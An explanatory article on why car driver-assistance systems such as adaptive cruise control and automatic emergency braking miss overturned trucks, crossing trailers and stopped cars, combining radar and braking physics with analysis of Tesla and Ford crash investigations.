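# Why driver-assistance systems miss overturned trucks and other stationary hazards

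## How driver assistance turns sensor data into braking

Driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars use cameras, radar or other sensors to measure the road ahead, then warn the driver, steer, or work the accelerator and brakes. Cars with these systems engaged have repeatedly driven at speed into overturned trucks, trailers across the road and cars standing still in a lane, all of which an attentive person would have seen in good time. On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with its steering and speed under automatic control hit a stationary Honda on Interstate 10 in San Antonio at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. According to the recorded data, neither the Mach-E's driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, analysed that crash and a similar one eight days later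 in Philadelphia. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), also describes how braking is divided among the Mach-E's functions.

### Level 2

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. While engaged, a Level 2 system controls both steering and speed, and the human watches the road and takes over when needed. Engineers use the term object and event detection and response (OEDR) for noticing hazards and reacting to them. At Level 2 the driver remains responsible for OEDR, even though the car also uses sensors to detect and respond to some hazards. The chart in *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) states that the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. BlueCruise, the Ford system in both crashes, is Level 2 even in its hands-free mode.

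SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) excludes emergency braking and other active safety functions from driving automation because they step in only briefly and leave the driver's role unchanged. So a Level 2 car usually has an emergency braking function that brakes hard and is separate from the automation's gentler braking. On the Mach-E, a driver could switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise.

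### Cruise control, warning and emergency braking

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver sets on an open road and slows the car gently to keep a gap behind a slower vehicle. The international standard, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), defines ACC's aim as supporting and relieving the driver "in a convenient manner". It does not require ACC to respond to stationary targets. A system that works down to standstill must stop behind a vehicle it was already following, as in a traffic jam, but need not respond to a vehicle that was stationary when the sensors first detected it. The draft fourth edition keeps this exemption.

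ACC also brakes weakly by design. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) treats it as a comfort function and models it with a maximum deceleration of 3 m/s², about a third of what a car can manage on a dry road. Production cars also cap ACC's braking. In *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) examined drives in which a Tesla Model X, a Honda Civic and a Toyota Prius followed a human driver who slowed down sharply. The strongest braking that ACC applied fell roughly linearly with speed, so the cap was tightest at the speeds where a car needs the most road to stop. The researchers conjecture that designers chose this for comfort and warn that it may be a safety problem.

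Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver but does not brake. On the Mach-E, it shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. A needless chime does little harm, so FCW can act on weaker evidence than braking requires. For a moving object, a radar detection alone may be enough.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard when a collision is imminent and the driver has not responded, or adds force when the driver brakes too softly. UN Regulation 152, reproduced in the Australian Government's consultation draft of *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), requires a braking demand of at least 5.0 m/s². For a collision with a car ahead, the warning should normally come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking. AEB needs more certainty than the other two functions, and on the Mach-E it acts only when camera and radar data together give high confidence.

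### The chain from sensor to brake

*Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides an assistance system into sensors, perception, planning and control. For a car approaching an obstacle, those four blocks break down into seven steps. Real products merge some steps or run them in a different order, but the system can miss an obstacle at any step.

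A camera records the light that reaches it. Radar emits radio waves and lidar emits laser light, and both measure what comes back. The Mach-E had a forward camera at the top of the windshield, a mid-range radar behind the middle of the front bumper, and short-range radars at the corners. The sensors miss an obstacle if it is out of range, covers too few pixels, disappears in darkness or fog, or is behind the vehicle in front. Forward detection also works better in the middle of the lane than at its edges, according to *Detection of surroundings and traffic*, a section of a Volvo Cars owner's manual.

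**Detection and classification.** Software then picks objects out of the raw data and, in most camera systems, gives each one a category such as car or pedestrian. A radar filter may discard the echo of a stopped truck because the truck approaches the car at the same speed as the road and the signs around it. A camera network may have no category that fits the object. Volvo Cars says identification can fail for uncommon vehicles, trailers with oddly shaped loads, and obstacles "angled in ways that create an unknown silhouette", a description that seems to fit a truck on its side well.

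Radar measures distance from the travel time of the echo and closing speed from the shift in its frequency. A single camera measures neither directly, so software has to estimate both from the image. The system can then divide distance by closing speed to get the time to collision. For a car moving at 25 m/s towards a stopped car 100 metres ahead, this is 4 seconds. If the system overestimates the distance, it also overestimates the time to collision. Overhanging or projecting parts can cause such errors because they make the distance harder to identify. Volvo Cars also warns that flatbed trailers and trailers with high load beds often have too little surface at the height where forward detection concentrates.

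**Fusion and tracking.** Sensor fusion combines data from the different sensors into one list of objects, tracks each object over time, and assigns it a confidence value. The system can miss an obstacle at this stage if the sensors give conflicting readings. In Philadelphia, a Mach-E was approaching a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph. Its camera system detected no threat. The fusion system detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, about 13 metres away, and the NTSB thinks this detection most likely came from radar alone. The confidence was too low for AEB, which never requested braking. It was high enough for a warning request, but only in the last 0.2 seconds, far too late for any driver to react.

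Most objects on the road ahead are harmless, so the software has to predict the car's path and select whatever is in the way. On a curve, it may assign a stopped car to the neighbouring lane or lose track of the vehicle ahead. Ford told the NTSB that the software is more likely to select the wrong target at long range, which is the range that matters at high speed.

**Threat assessment.** The system checks whether the selected object meets its conditions for acting. In the simple model used in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), ACC controls the car while time to collision stays above a threshold that varies with speed, and AEB takes over below it. A system can also rule out an object before calculating time to collision. The commercial radar system in *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021)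 requests braking when time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds, but computes that time only for vehicles crossing the car's path at more than 2 m/s. This is sensible in a feature for crossing traffic in towns, but it means the system never computes a time to collision for a stationary vehicle, even one in full view of the radar.

Finally, the system sends a request to the instrument panel for a warning or to the brakes to slow the car. A correct decision can still fail if it comes too late or if the function that made it cannot brake hard enough. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the limit on how hard adaptive cruise control can brake may leave dangerously small gaps or lead to a crash.

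### Missed detections and false alarms

A missed detection occurs when the system does not report a real obstacle or does not treat it as a threat. The Elantra in Philadelphia therefore counts as missed, even though the fusion system registered it. A false alarm is a warning or intervention when no hazard is present. False alarms that trigger the brakes, which drivers call phantom braking, endanger the traffic behind.

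The two errors are tied together because the system acts on a score. Call the confidence that an object is a hazard *s* and the threshold for braking *θ*. The system brakes when *s* ≥ *θ*. Then

- miss rate = P(*s* < *θ*, given a real hazard)
- false-alarm rate = P(*s* ≥ *θ*, given no hazard)

Stopped cars and harmless bridges overlap in their scores, so no threshold *θ* separates them cleanly. Lowering it makes the system brake for more stopped cars but also for more bridges, and raising it does the reverse. Better sensors or better recognition can reduce both missed cars and false braking, because they make the two groups' scores overlap less. Waiting for more data also helps, but at 70 mph the car travels another 3 metres with every extra tenth of a second.

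Designers have reason to set a high threshold for braking because harmless structures far outnumber stopped vehicles on an ordinary road. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and barriers for every vehicle standing in its lane. If its AEB system mistakes one in a thousand of those structures for a hazard, it will brake unnecessarily ten times for each real emergency. Drivers would not put up with that for long. Under UN Regulation 152, false warnings and false braking should not be so frequent that they encourage drivers to switch the system off.

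Above 65 mph, ACC on the Ford Mach-E does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford set this limit because the system might mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stopped vehicles and brake suddenly in traffic. The ISO standard calls for a statement in the owner's manual when a system does not respond to stationary targets. The Mach-E manual contained general warnings about ACC's limitations but did not mention the 65 mph limit.

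### How far ahead a system must recognise a stopped object

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, and *a* the deceleration. The term v·t is the road covered during the delay. The term v²/(2a) is the braking itself, and because it contains the square of the speed, a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance. Tyre grip sets the upper limit on *a*. *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021) accordingly writes the minimum braking distance as v²/(2μg), with μ for the friction between tyre and road and g for gravitational acceleration. UN Regulation 152 takes 9 m/s² as the benchmark for a dry road with good grip.

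At 70 mph, or 31.3 m/s, and with no delay at all, the formula gives these distances:

| Braking | Deceleration | Distance to stop | Time to collision when braking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, typical of ACC | 3 m/s² | 163 m | 5.2 s |
| Minimum AEB demand in UN Regulation 152 | 5 m/s² | 98 m | 3.1 s |
| Emergency braking on a dry road | 9 m/s² | 54 m | 1.7 s |

At 70 mph, each second of delay adds another 31 metres to the stopping distance. ACC adds some delay because it has to increase its braking gradually. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* cites a limit of 2.5 m/s³ on the rate of increase at speeds above 20 m/s. ACC therefore needs 1.2 seconds to reach 3 m/s², which lengthens the stop by about 19 metres. To stop for a stationary car, ACC must have recognised it and selected it as the object in its path about 180 metres before reaching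 it.

A warning has to leave the driver time to react. At 70 mph, with an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 9 m/s², the alert must come about 100 metres before the obstacle. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can wait until 54 metres and still stop the car, provided that full braking is available at once. If it starts later, it can still reduce the harm. Full braking from 30 metres, for example, cuts the impact speed to about 47 mph.

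At 70 mph, only the shorter distances apply to the Mach-E, because its adaptive cruise control does not brake for a stationary car at that speed, however early the sensors detect it. That leaves the driver, the warning, and an emergency braking system that needs high confidence from the camera and radar together by the time the obstacle is 54 metres away.

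## Crashes into trucks lying or crossing in the road

Much of the public evidence on crashes between cars with driver assistance and trucks lying on their side or crossing the lane comes from five cases. All five cars were Teslas, and Autopilot was reportedly on in each. Autopilot is Tesla's Level 2 system. It combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's version of ACC, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

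The number of Teslas in these crashes does not prove that other makes would have stopped. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, asked other manufacturers how they find out about crashes. Most rely mainly on customers' claims, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), whereas a Tesla can report a serious crash automatically over the mobile network. But the same document calls Tesla an outlier, because Tesla paired a permissive system with weak checks on the driver's attention.

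### Trucks on their side

At 6:35 a.m. on June 1, 2020, a delivery driver on Taiwan's National Highway 1 swerved to avoid a car that had slowed in front of him, and his truck rolled over. According to The Drive's *Autopilot Blamed for Tesla's Crash Into Overturned Truck* (2020), it lay across the two left-most lanes with its roof towards the approaching traffic. Nine minutes later, in clear, sunny weather, a Tesla Model 3 came up the inside lane at about 110 km/h (68 mph). Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* describes footage in which the truck driver stands 25 to 30 metres in front of the wreck, trying to warn people, and then has to get out of the way. Smoke came off the Tesla's tyres as it reached the spot where he had stood. The car went through the roof of the truck and halfway into the cargo box. Neither driver was seriously hurt.

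At 110 km/h a car covers 30 metres in a second. Braking that late, even at 9 m/s², the Tesla would still have hit the truck at 70 to 80 km/h. The footage shows another vehicle slowing and driving around the truck, as Fox News reported in *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020). A warning sign stood 100 metres before the wreck, apparently put there by the truck driver, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react to the sign and then braked fully could have stopped just short of the truck.

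The only evidence of Autopilot's role is the Tesla driver's account. He told police that he had set it to 110 km/h and thought it would slow down or stop for any obstacle. That may well be true, but he had just hit a truck in daylight and had a reason to blame the car. Nobody had analysed the car's recorder when CleanTechnica published *The Latest “My Tesla Ran Into A Really Big Truck While On Autopilot” Kerfuffle* (2020) the day after the crash. The explanations circulating at the time (white paint, an odd shape, reflected sun) were guesses by other Tesla owners.

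The footage is good evidence of how the car moved, but it cannot show whether the driver or the car applied the brakes. The car also held its speed as it approached a man standing in its lane, which the truck's unfamiliar shape does not explain. The software may have missed him too, or it may have detected him but not braked at that speed, or Autopilot may not have been driving.

At about 2:30 a.m. on May 5, 2021, a Tesla Model 3 hit an overturned semi-truck in the dark on Interstate 210 in Fontana, California. The crash killed the car's driver, 35-year-old Steven Hendrickson, and seriously injured a man who was helping the truck driver out of the wreck. The truck had therefore been lying there long enough for someone to stop and reach it.

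On May 13 the California Highway Patrol announced that the car had been on Autopilot, and news outlets repeated the claim in headlines such as FOX 11's *Officials: Tesla in fatal crash on the 210 Freeway near Fontana was on Autopilot*. A day later the patrol retracted the statement, saying it had yet to determine what driving mode the car was in, as InsideEVs reported in *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*. NHTSA also opened an investigation, but did not mention Fontana in its 2024 summary of the Autopilot cases.

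Much of what has come out since is from the *Wall Street Journal*, which obtained video and partial data from the crash. According to its video report, transcribed on the language-learning site VoiceTube, the car was on Autopilot. Tesla says the car warned Hendrickson 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and began to brake before the impact. Autosteer issues these warnings, so Tesla's defence implies that Autopilot was on for at least part of the drive. Tesla's account leaves out when the warnings came, and 19 in the last few minutes would mean something quite different from 19 over a long commute.

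Experts who studied the material for the *Journal* thought the software failed to recognize the overturned double trailer because it had not been trained on pictures of one, while a person would have seen at once that something big was in the road. This is a plausible interpretation of the video, but confirming it would require the record of Autopilot's decisions, which is in the car's internal computer. Hendrickson's widow, whose suit against Tesla was due for trial in 2025, had not received that data more than a year after her lawyers asked for it. The *Journal*'s narration also omits the car's speed and the distance at which the truck came into view, and without those nobody can work out whether an alert driver could have stopped.

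For a similar crash near Los Angeles in the same year, the *Journal* got raw data from an anonymous hacker. One of the Tesla's cameras detected a crashed pickup truck in the road and another did not, and the car drove into the truck at full speed without ever recognising it. The leaked data has no official chain of custody, but it gives a glimpse of what the perception software registered, which the Fontana record lacks. John Bernal, a former Tesla employee who labelled training images, told the newspaper that poorly calibrated cameras could place the same truck in positions six feet apart. Tesla had fired him after he posted videos of Autopilot failures, so he is hardly a neutral witness, but his account would fit a mismatch between two cameras.

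The *Journal* also had computers from salvaged Teslas, which it sent to hackers to extract their data, according to Notebookcheck. By matching state crash reports to the federal database, it pieced together 222 of the more than 1,000 crashes that Tesla had reported. In 31 of them, a car on Autopilot failed to stop or yield for an obstacle in front of it, and this group had the most serious injuries and deaths. The 222 crashes are only those for which the paper could find matching records, so 31 in 222 is not a reliable estimate of how common the failure is.

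### Trailers across the road

For crossing trailers the record is much better, because the NTSB investigated two of the crashes with data from the cars.

On May 7, 2016, at 4:36 p.m., a Tesla Model S was heading east on US 27A near Williston, Florida, at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. The road was dry, the weather clear, and the sun high behind the car. An oncoming truck pulling a refrigerated trailer turned left across the highway. The Tesla hit the right side of the trailer and passed under it. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver.

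NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives a sight distance of 1,132 feet (345 metres), which allowed the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The trailer blocked the lane for only part of that time, because a witness saw the Tesla come over the crest of the road before the truck began to turn. Still, a driver watching the road would have seen a large truck start to cross and had time to slow down.

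According to the car's log, the driver's last input came 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he raised the set speed to 74 mph. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. Neither he nor the car braked. The log contains no record of the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object, and cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds.

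This official data has two gaps. The car had no standard event data recorder, so the investigators relied on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the log. The camera images they recovered also did not show the crash. An empty log is not enough to determine whether the camera failed to detect the trailer, the radar discarded it, or one sensor detected it without confirmation from the other.

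The second crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, is better documented. At 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a Model 3 was travelling south on US 441 at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. Civil twilight would begin four minutes later, so there was some light in the sky, but the junction had no street lamps. A truck with an empty 53-foot trailer slowed almost to a stop at a stop sign at a farm exit, then pulled out to cross the highway at about 11 mph.

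Jeremy Banner, the Tesla's driver, had switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before it. For the last 7.7 seconds the car detected no hands on the wheel, too short a time to set off a warning. About 4 seconds before the crash, a security camera filmed another car passing in front of the truck, which then moved into the southbound lanes. The Tesla did not slow down. It struck the trailer just behind the middle, lost its roof, and coasted for another 1,680 feet (about 510 metres). Banner died in the crash.

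These figures give a rough estimate of how long the truck was in the Tesla's path before the crash. The car hit the 68.4-foot truck about 42 feet behind its front bumper. At 11 mph the truck took 2.6 seconds to move that far, while the Tesla covered 80 metres. Stopping from 69 mph at 9 m/s² takes about 53 metres. An emergency braking system that reacted only once the truck was in the lane therefore had less than a second to recognise it and still stop in time. A person had longer, because the truck was visible as it approached the road.

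NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* also reports that the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as it crossed, and that no camera detection ever matched the radar data. Emergency braking required matching detections from both sensors. The wording implies that the camera detected the truck at least intermittently, so the software did not miss it in quite the way that the Williston log suggests.

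The investigators had the log, the data recorder's report and about six seconds of video from the forward camera. But the account of what the software perceived comes from Tesla, so it is weaker evidence than the speeds and timings. A trial might have tested that account, but Tesla settled the suit over the crash first, as Blumberg reported in *Tesla Settled Suit Over Autopilot Crash With Truck Crossing Highway* (2025). The terms are confidential, according to Sri in *Tesla Settles 2019 Model 3 Autopilot Crash Lawsuit Days Before Separate Trial*.

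In the third case, south of Warrenton, Virginia, the car did detect something. On July 19, 2023, a tractor-trailer was pulling out of a truck stop onto US 29 when a Model Y struck its side and went under it, according to Northern Virginia Magazine's *Safety Regulators Looking Into Tesla Crash Where Warrenton Bakery Owner Died* (2023). The car's driver, Pablo Teodoro, was 57.

The sheriff's office obtained data from the car's recorder with a search warrant, and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2023) gives some of the results. Autopilot was in use, and the car was going 70 mph in a 45 mph zone. The system had detected something in the roadway and was sending messages to the driver. The brakes came on one second before impact, but the sheriff's spokesman would not say whether Teodoro or the car had applied them.

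One second of full braking takes about 20 mph off a car's speed, so the Tesla would still have hit the trailer at around 50 mph. The sheriff's office concluded that a driver keeping to the speed limit would have had time to stop completely. This is plausible, since full braking takes 22 metres from 45 mph and 54 metres from 70 mph. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and found that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. The published results omit how early the messages began, which is the most important detail for judging the system.

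As at Williston, an attentive driver could often have seen the hazard well before these crashes. NHTSA examined 109 cases in which a Tesla struck something in its path during suspected Autopilot use and for which data showed when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. It was visible for less than two seconds in only 8. The hazards included other vehicles, objects and people, not just trucks.

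### Emergency braking built for rear-end collisions

AEB did not activate at Williston or Delray Beach. Tesla had not designed the system in either car to brake for a crossing truck. Manufacturers built early AEB for rear-end collisions. After Williston, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none indicated that its AEB systems up to model year 2016 would brake for a vehicle crossing the path. NHTSA also ran track tests on a Model S and a Mercedes C300. According to the NTSB, the Tesla avoided a crash in most of the rear-end scenarios, but neither car responded effectively to a target that crossed straight in front of it or turned left across its path.

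Test methods had the same gap. From 2007 NHTSA developed ways to assess automatic braking and identified eight types of crash between vehicles. It could not validate tests for the straight crossing and the left turn across the path, the two types most like the Williston crash. Little had changed by 2019. Tesla told the NTSB that neither FCW nor AEB on the Delray Beach car was meant to react to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. Other systems then on the market were also designed to detect vehicles travelling in line with the car, and NHTSA tested collision warnings only up to 45 mph.

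The geometry of rear-end crashes explains why engineers started with them. A car ahead moves along the same path, so the system can track it for many seconds. A crossing truck is outside that path until its front bumper enters the lane, and by then the system may have a second left to decide whether to brake. To brake earlier, it would have to predict that a truck at a side road won't stop. Most do stop, and every wrong prediction would cause phantom braking.

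The limits of the design only partly explain the crash at Williston. In 2016 Tesla's cruise control had an additional emergency braking feature for objects in the path that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle. It worked only if the radar detected the object too. Once the trailer was across the lane, this feature could in principle have acted on it, but nothing in the log indicates that it did. Predicting where a truck will go is hard, and leaving it out was a defensible choice in 2016, but the system also failed to register a trailer that already blocked the road.

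The crossing-traffic exemption does not explain the Taiwan and Fontana crashes. A truck on its side is stationary in the lane, so it is more like a stopped car at the end of a queue than a truck crossing a junction. According to the NTSB, Tesla designed the 2015 Model S's system to recognise both slow and stopped vehicles ahead in the same lane, which conflicts with a car expert's claim in the Taiwanese press that Tesla's automatic braking worked only for moving vehicles. The Taiwan car was a different model, so the NTSB's description may not apply to it, but an overturned truck seems to be something AEB was supposed to handle, provided the software recognises it as a vehicle.

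### The view from the camera

A car's camera usually records trucks from behind, where each looks like an upright rectangle about as wide as its lane, with a lamp on each side, a number plate, and wheels on the road. The camera did not have this view in any of the five crashes.

| Crash | What faced the camera | Evidence for what the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2020 | Roof of a white box truck, in sunshine | Traffic-camera footage; only the driver's word that Autopilot was on |
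| Fontana, 2021 | Overturned double trailer at night, with lights in unusual positions | Video and partial data obtained by a newspaper; Tesla's statement |
| Williston, 2016 | Right side of a refrigerated trailer, in daylight | Official: the car's log, retrieved and interpreted by Tesla |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Left side of a 53-foot trailer, just before twilight | Official: log, data recorder and video; Tesla's account of the perception |
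| Warrenton, 2023 | Side of a turning tractor-trailer | Official: data recorder, as summarised by the sheriff's office |

The roof is about the plainest side of a box truck, a pale, flat panel with no wheels, lamps or number plate. If the truck in Taiwan had come to rest the other way round, the camera would have faced its underside, with the axles and wheels visible but turned ninety degrees.

A trailer seen from the side still has its wheels on the ground, but they may be far from the part the car is about to hit. A 53-foot trailer is longer than the combined width of four 12-foot lanes. From a car heading for its middle, the trailer appears as a horizontal band across the view, with the road continuing underneath. The lower edge of the Delray Beach trailer was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the ground. It was half-light, and the trailer had amber marker lamps and a strip of red and white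 reflective tape along that edge. Regulations require these markings so that human drivers notice a trailer.

The damage at Williston shows how open the space under a trailer is. There was almost nothing to hit at bumper height, so the front of the car passed beneath the trailer, and a lamp below the side rail scraped the rear of the bonnet, about 3 feet up. The airbags did not go off until the car hit a utility pole 8.4 seconds later, most likely because the trailer had slowed it so little. Volvo Cars' warning about trailers with high load beds describes this problem.

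The gap cannot fully explain these crashes, because cars on Autopilot have also hit trucks that probably had no such opening. At around 4 a.m. on February 18, 2023, a Model S travelling at 70 mph drove into a ladder fire truck parked across lanes of Interstate 680 in California, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother. A fire truck's bodywork reaches well down towards the road, so the car faced a solid obstacle at bumper height. This case also ended in a confidential settlement, so a jury never heard the evidence.

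Radar should help in all of these cases because it does not rely on a truck's appearance. At Delray Beach, the car had a working radar, but its data never matched the camera's. A trailer crossing at a right angle has no speed along the car's line of travel, so a radar filter may discard its echo, as it may a stopped truck's.

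## Why radar discards stationary objects

A car radar usually detects a stationary truck in the road, but software then discards the detection when it sorts the echoes. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, reviewed research papers, test reports and owner's manuals. They found that radar can detect stationary objects well, but that systems often ignore those detections to avoid braking for bridges and signs.

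### Distance, speed and angle

Car radars work at around 77 GHz, where the wavelength λ is about 4 millimetres. Modern ones send out a series of short chirps, each rising steadily in frequency. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies gives the delay τ. The distance is then

r = c·τ/2

where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from a truck 150 metres away takes one microsecond. Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues, in *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving*, put the range of common modern sensors at over 200 metres, with an accuracy of 0.1 metres.

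If the car is closing in on the object, the echo also comes back at a slightly higher frequency. This is the Doppler shift,

f = 2·v_r/λ

where v_r is the closing speed along the straight line from the radar to the object. At 70 mph, a stationary object dead ahead shifts the echo by about 16 kHz. Most car radars can separate two speeds that differ by around 0.25 m/s, according to Brühl, Glönkler and colleagues (2025), in *SAFERad*.

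Radar's main weakness is measuring angle. The radar has a row of antennas, and an echo from one side reaches the nearest antenna slightly before the others. Software calculates the direction from these small time differences. It can tell two directions apart only if they differ by at least roughly λ/*D* radians, where λ is the radar's wavelength and *D* is the width of the row. A row 5.5 centimetres wide can separate directions about 4° apart, while separating directions 0.5° apart takes a row about 44 centimetres wide. To measure height, the radar also needs antennas stacked vertically, and most car radars have few of those. Kabuli and Foster (2025), in *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar*, explain that designers favour horizontal angles because traffic moves in a plane.

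### The same closing speed for everything that stands still

A stationary object at an angle θ from the car's direction of travel closes at

v_r = v·cos θ

where *v* is the car's own speed. Far ahead, θ is small for everything near the road, and the cosine of a small angle is almost exactly 1. These are the values for a car at 70 mph (31.3 m/s) and objects 150 metres away:

| Object | Angle from the direction of travel | Closing speed |
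|---|---|---|
| Stopped truck in the lane | 0° | 31.30 m/s |
| Barrier 4 m to the side | 1.5° | 31.29 m/s |
| Sign 5.5 m above the road | 2.1° | 31.28 m/s |
| Bridge pier 8 m to the side | 3.1° | 31.26 m/s |

The largest difference in speed from the truck is 0.04 m/s, far less than the radar can resolve. An object at that distance would have to be 19 metres off the car's line to differ by 0.25 m/s.

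*RadarTrack* (2025) describes a method that divides each detection's speed by cos θ, where θ is the angle between the car's direction of travel and the detected object. For every stationary object, the result is the speed of the car carrying the radar, so anything with a different result must be moving. The method can therefore use echoes from signposts and parked cars to measure the car's own speed. But it also groups a broken-down truck with the signposts, because both are stationary.

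### A beam wider than the lane

Radar measures angle coarsely, but this matters less for moving traffic. A car doing 60 mph next to a guardrail has a different Doppler shift from the guardrail, so the radar can separate the two even when they lie in the same direction. A stopped car has the same Doppler shift as the guardrail, so the radar can separate them only by distance and angle.

At 150 metres, a 4° beam is 2 × 150 × tan 2° = 10.5 metres wide, nearly three 12-foot lanes. The radar can locate a single strong reflector more precisely than that. But if a stopped car and a barrier post are equally far away, their echoes merge and may appear to come from somewhere between them.

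It is just as hard to tell signs from vehicles by their vertical angle. A sign 5.5 metres above the road is only 2.1° up at 150 metres, so a 4° beam aimed along the road can catch both the sign and a truck below it. Where the road ahead climbs at about 4 percent, a stopped car can appear as high as a sign would over a flat road. Braking also changes the angle by tipping down the nose of the car carrying the radar.

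An overhead sign gets easier to distinguish from an obstacle on the road as the car approaches, because the sign's angle above the radar increases. At 54 metres, the shortest distance in which full braking can stop a car travelling at 70 mph, the sign is nearly 6° up. Adaptive cruise control needs to distinguish the two at around 180 metres, where the angle is less than 2°.

Kabuli and Foster write that without a height measurement, radar data are not enough to determine whether a car can drive under, through or over an object. Overhead tree branches and tunnel roofs cause this problem, as do manhole covers in the road. Scholtes and Eckstein cite examples from real roads, using driving data from comma.ai, a company that sells add-on driver assistance. Automatic emergency braking acted without the driver intervening in ten cases, too few to give a rate, and overhead structures triggered two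 of them. The same data include needless braking for a plastic container and a metal plate on the road.

### Which echoes the software keeps

The first filter removes weak echoes. The radar compares each peak in the signal with the noise around it and keeps those that stand out enough, using a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate constant. Many systems then remove further weak echoes. This mostly affects the detection of pedestrians and cyclists, who reflect little. In tests by Brühl and colleagues, the harshest strength filter deleted 99 percent of the radar points on people in the car's path. A truck normally reflects far more, so strength filtering is less likely to be why the radar misses it. A flat side or roof turned away from the car could be an exception, because it reflects much of the signal elsewhere.

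The filter that can remove an overturned truck subtracts the car's own motion from each radar detection and drops any detection with almost no speed left. Brühl and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 m/s, which leaves some margin for errors in the car's own speed measurement. They chose it for driving at up to 30 km/h, and systems for motorways may use other values. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021), which looks for false detections, excludes stationary ones. If a stationary detection matches no object, the software cannot determine whether it is an error or a genuine reflection from the ground.

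A crossing truck can fall below the same cut-off. At Delray Beach, the truck was moving at 11 mph (4.9 m/s), almost entirely sideways. A part of the truck 80 metres away and 3 metres to the side of the Tesla's path was moving at about 0.2 m/s along the radar's line of sight. A 0.5 m/s filter would have treated that part as stationary. Tesla has not said publicly whether this happened.

Cars with driver assistance can still stop in a traffic jam because their software tracks objects over time. It groups nearby detections into an object, predicts where the object will be in the next scan, and looks for new detections there. When a car ahead brakes from 60 mph to a standstill, the software has already tracked it moving at a speed that identifies it as a vehicle. The stopped car's echo shows the same speed as a signpost's, but it appears where the software predicted, so the system continues to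 treat it as a vehicle.

The radar has not tracked any movement from a car that broke down ten minutes earlier. In *Perceiving with Confidence*, a blog post from the chip company NVIDIA, Cvijetic describes the radar data for a stationary object as a dense cluster of reflections that does not move. Traditional processing often cannot tell whether the cluster is a railing, a broken-down car or an overpass.

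The worst case is a cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary one. Radar waves can bounce off the road underneath the vehicle ahead and reach the stationary vehicle, so the radar may receive an echo from it before it is visible to any camera. If the filter drops stationary detections, the system cannot use that early echo.

### Warnings in the manuals

Manufacturers warn drivers about this, though often deep in the manual. Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions* says that if the car is following another at more than about 30 km/h (20 mph) and the target changes from a moving vehicle to a stationary one, the system will "ignore the stationary vehicle and instead accelerate to the stored speed". Below that speed, the system slows the car down. The car accelerates because the software has filtered out the stationary vehicle and treats the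 lane as empty once the moving one has gone.

*Understanding the Features of Your Vehicle*, a chapter of a Dodge Charger manual, gives the same situation as its example of when adaptive cruise control will not react. Volvo told S80 owners that the system does not brake for "oncoming, slow or stationary vehicles and objects". Suzuki warns Baleno drivers that the radar may not detect stopped vehicles and may mistake bridges, overpasses and road signs for a vehicle ahead.

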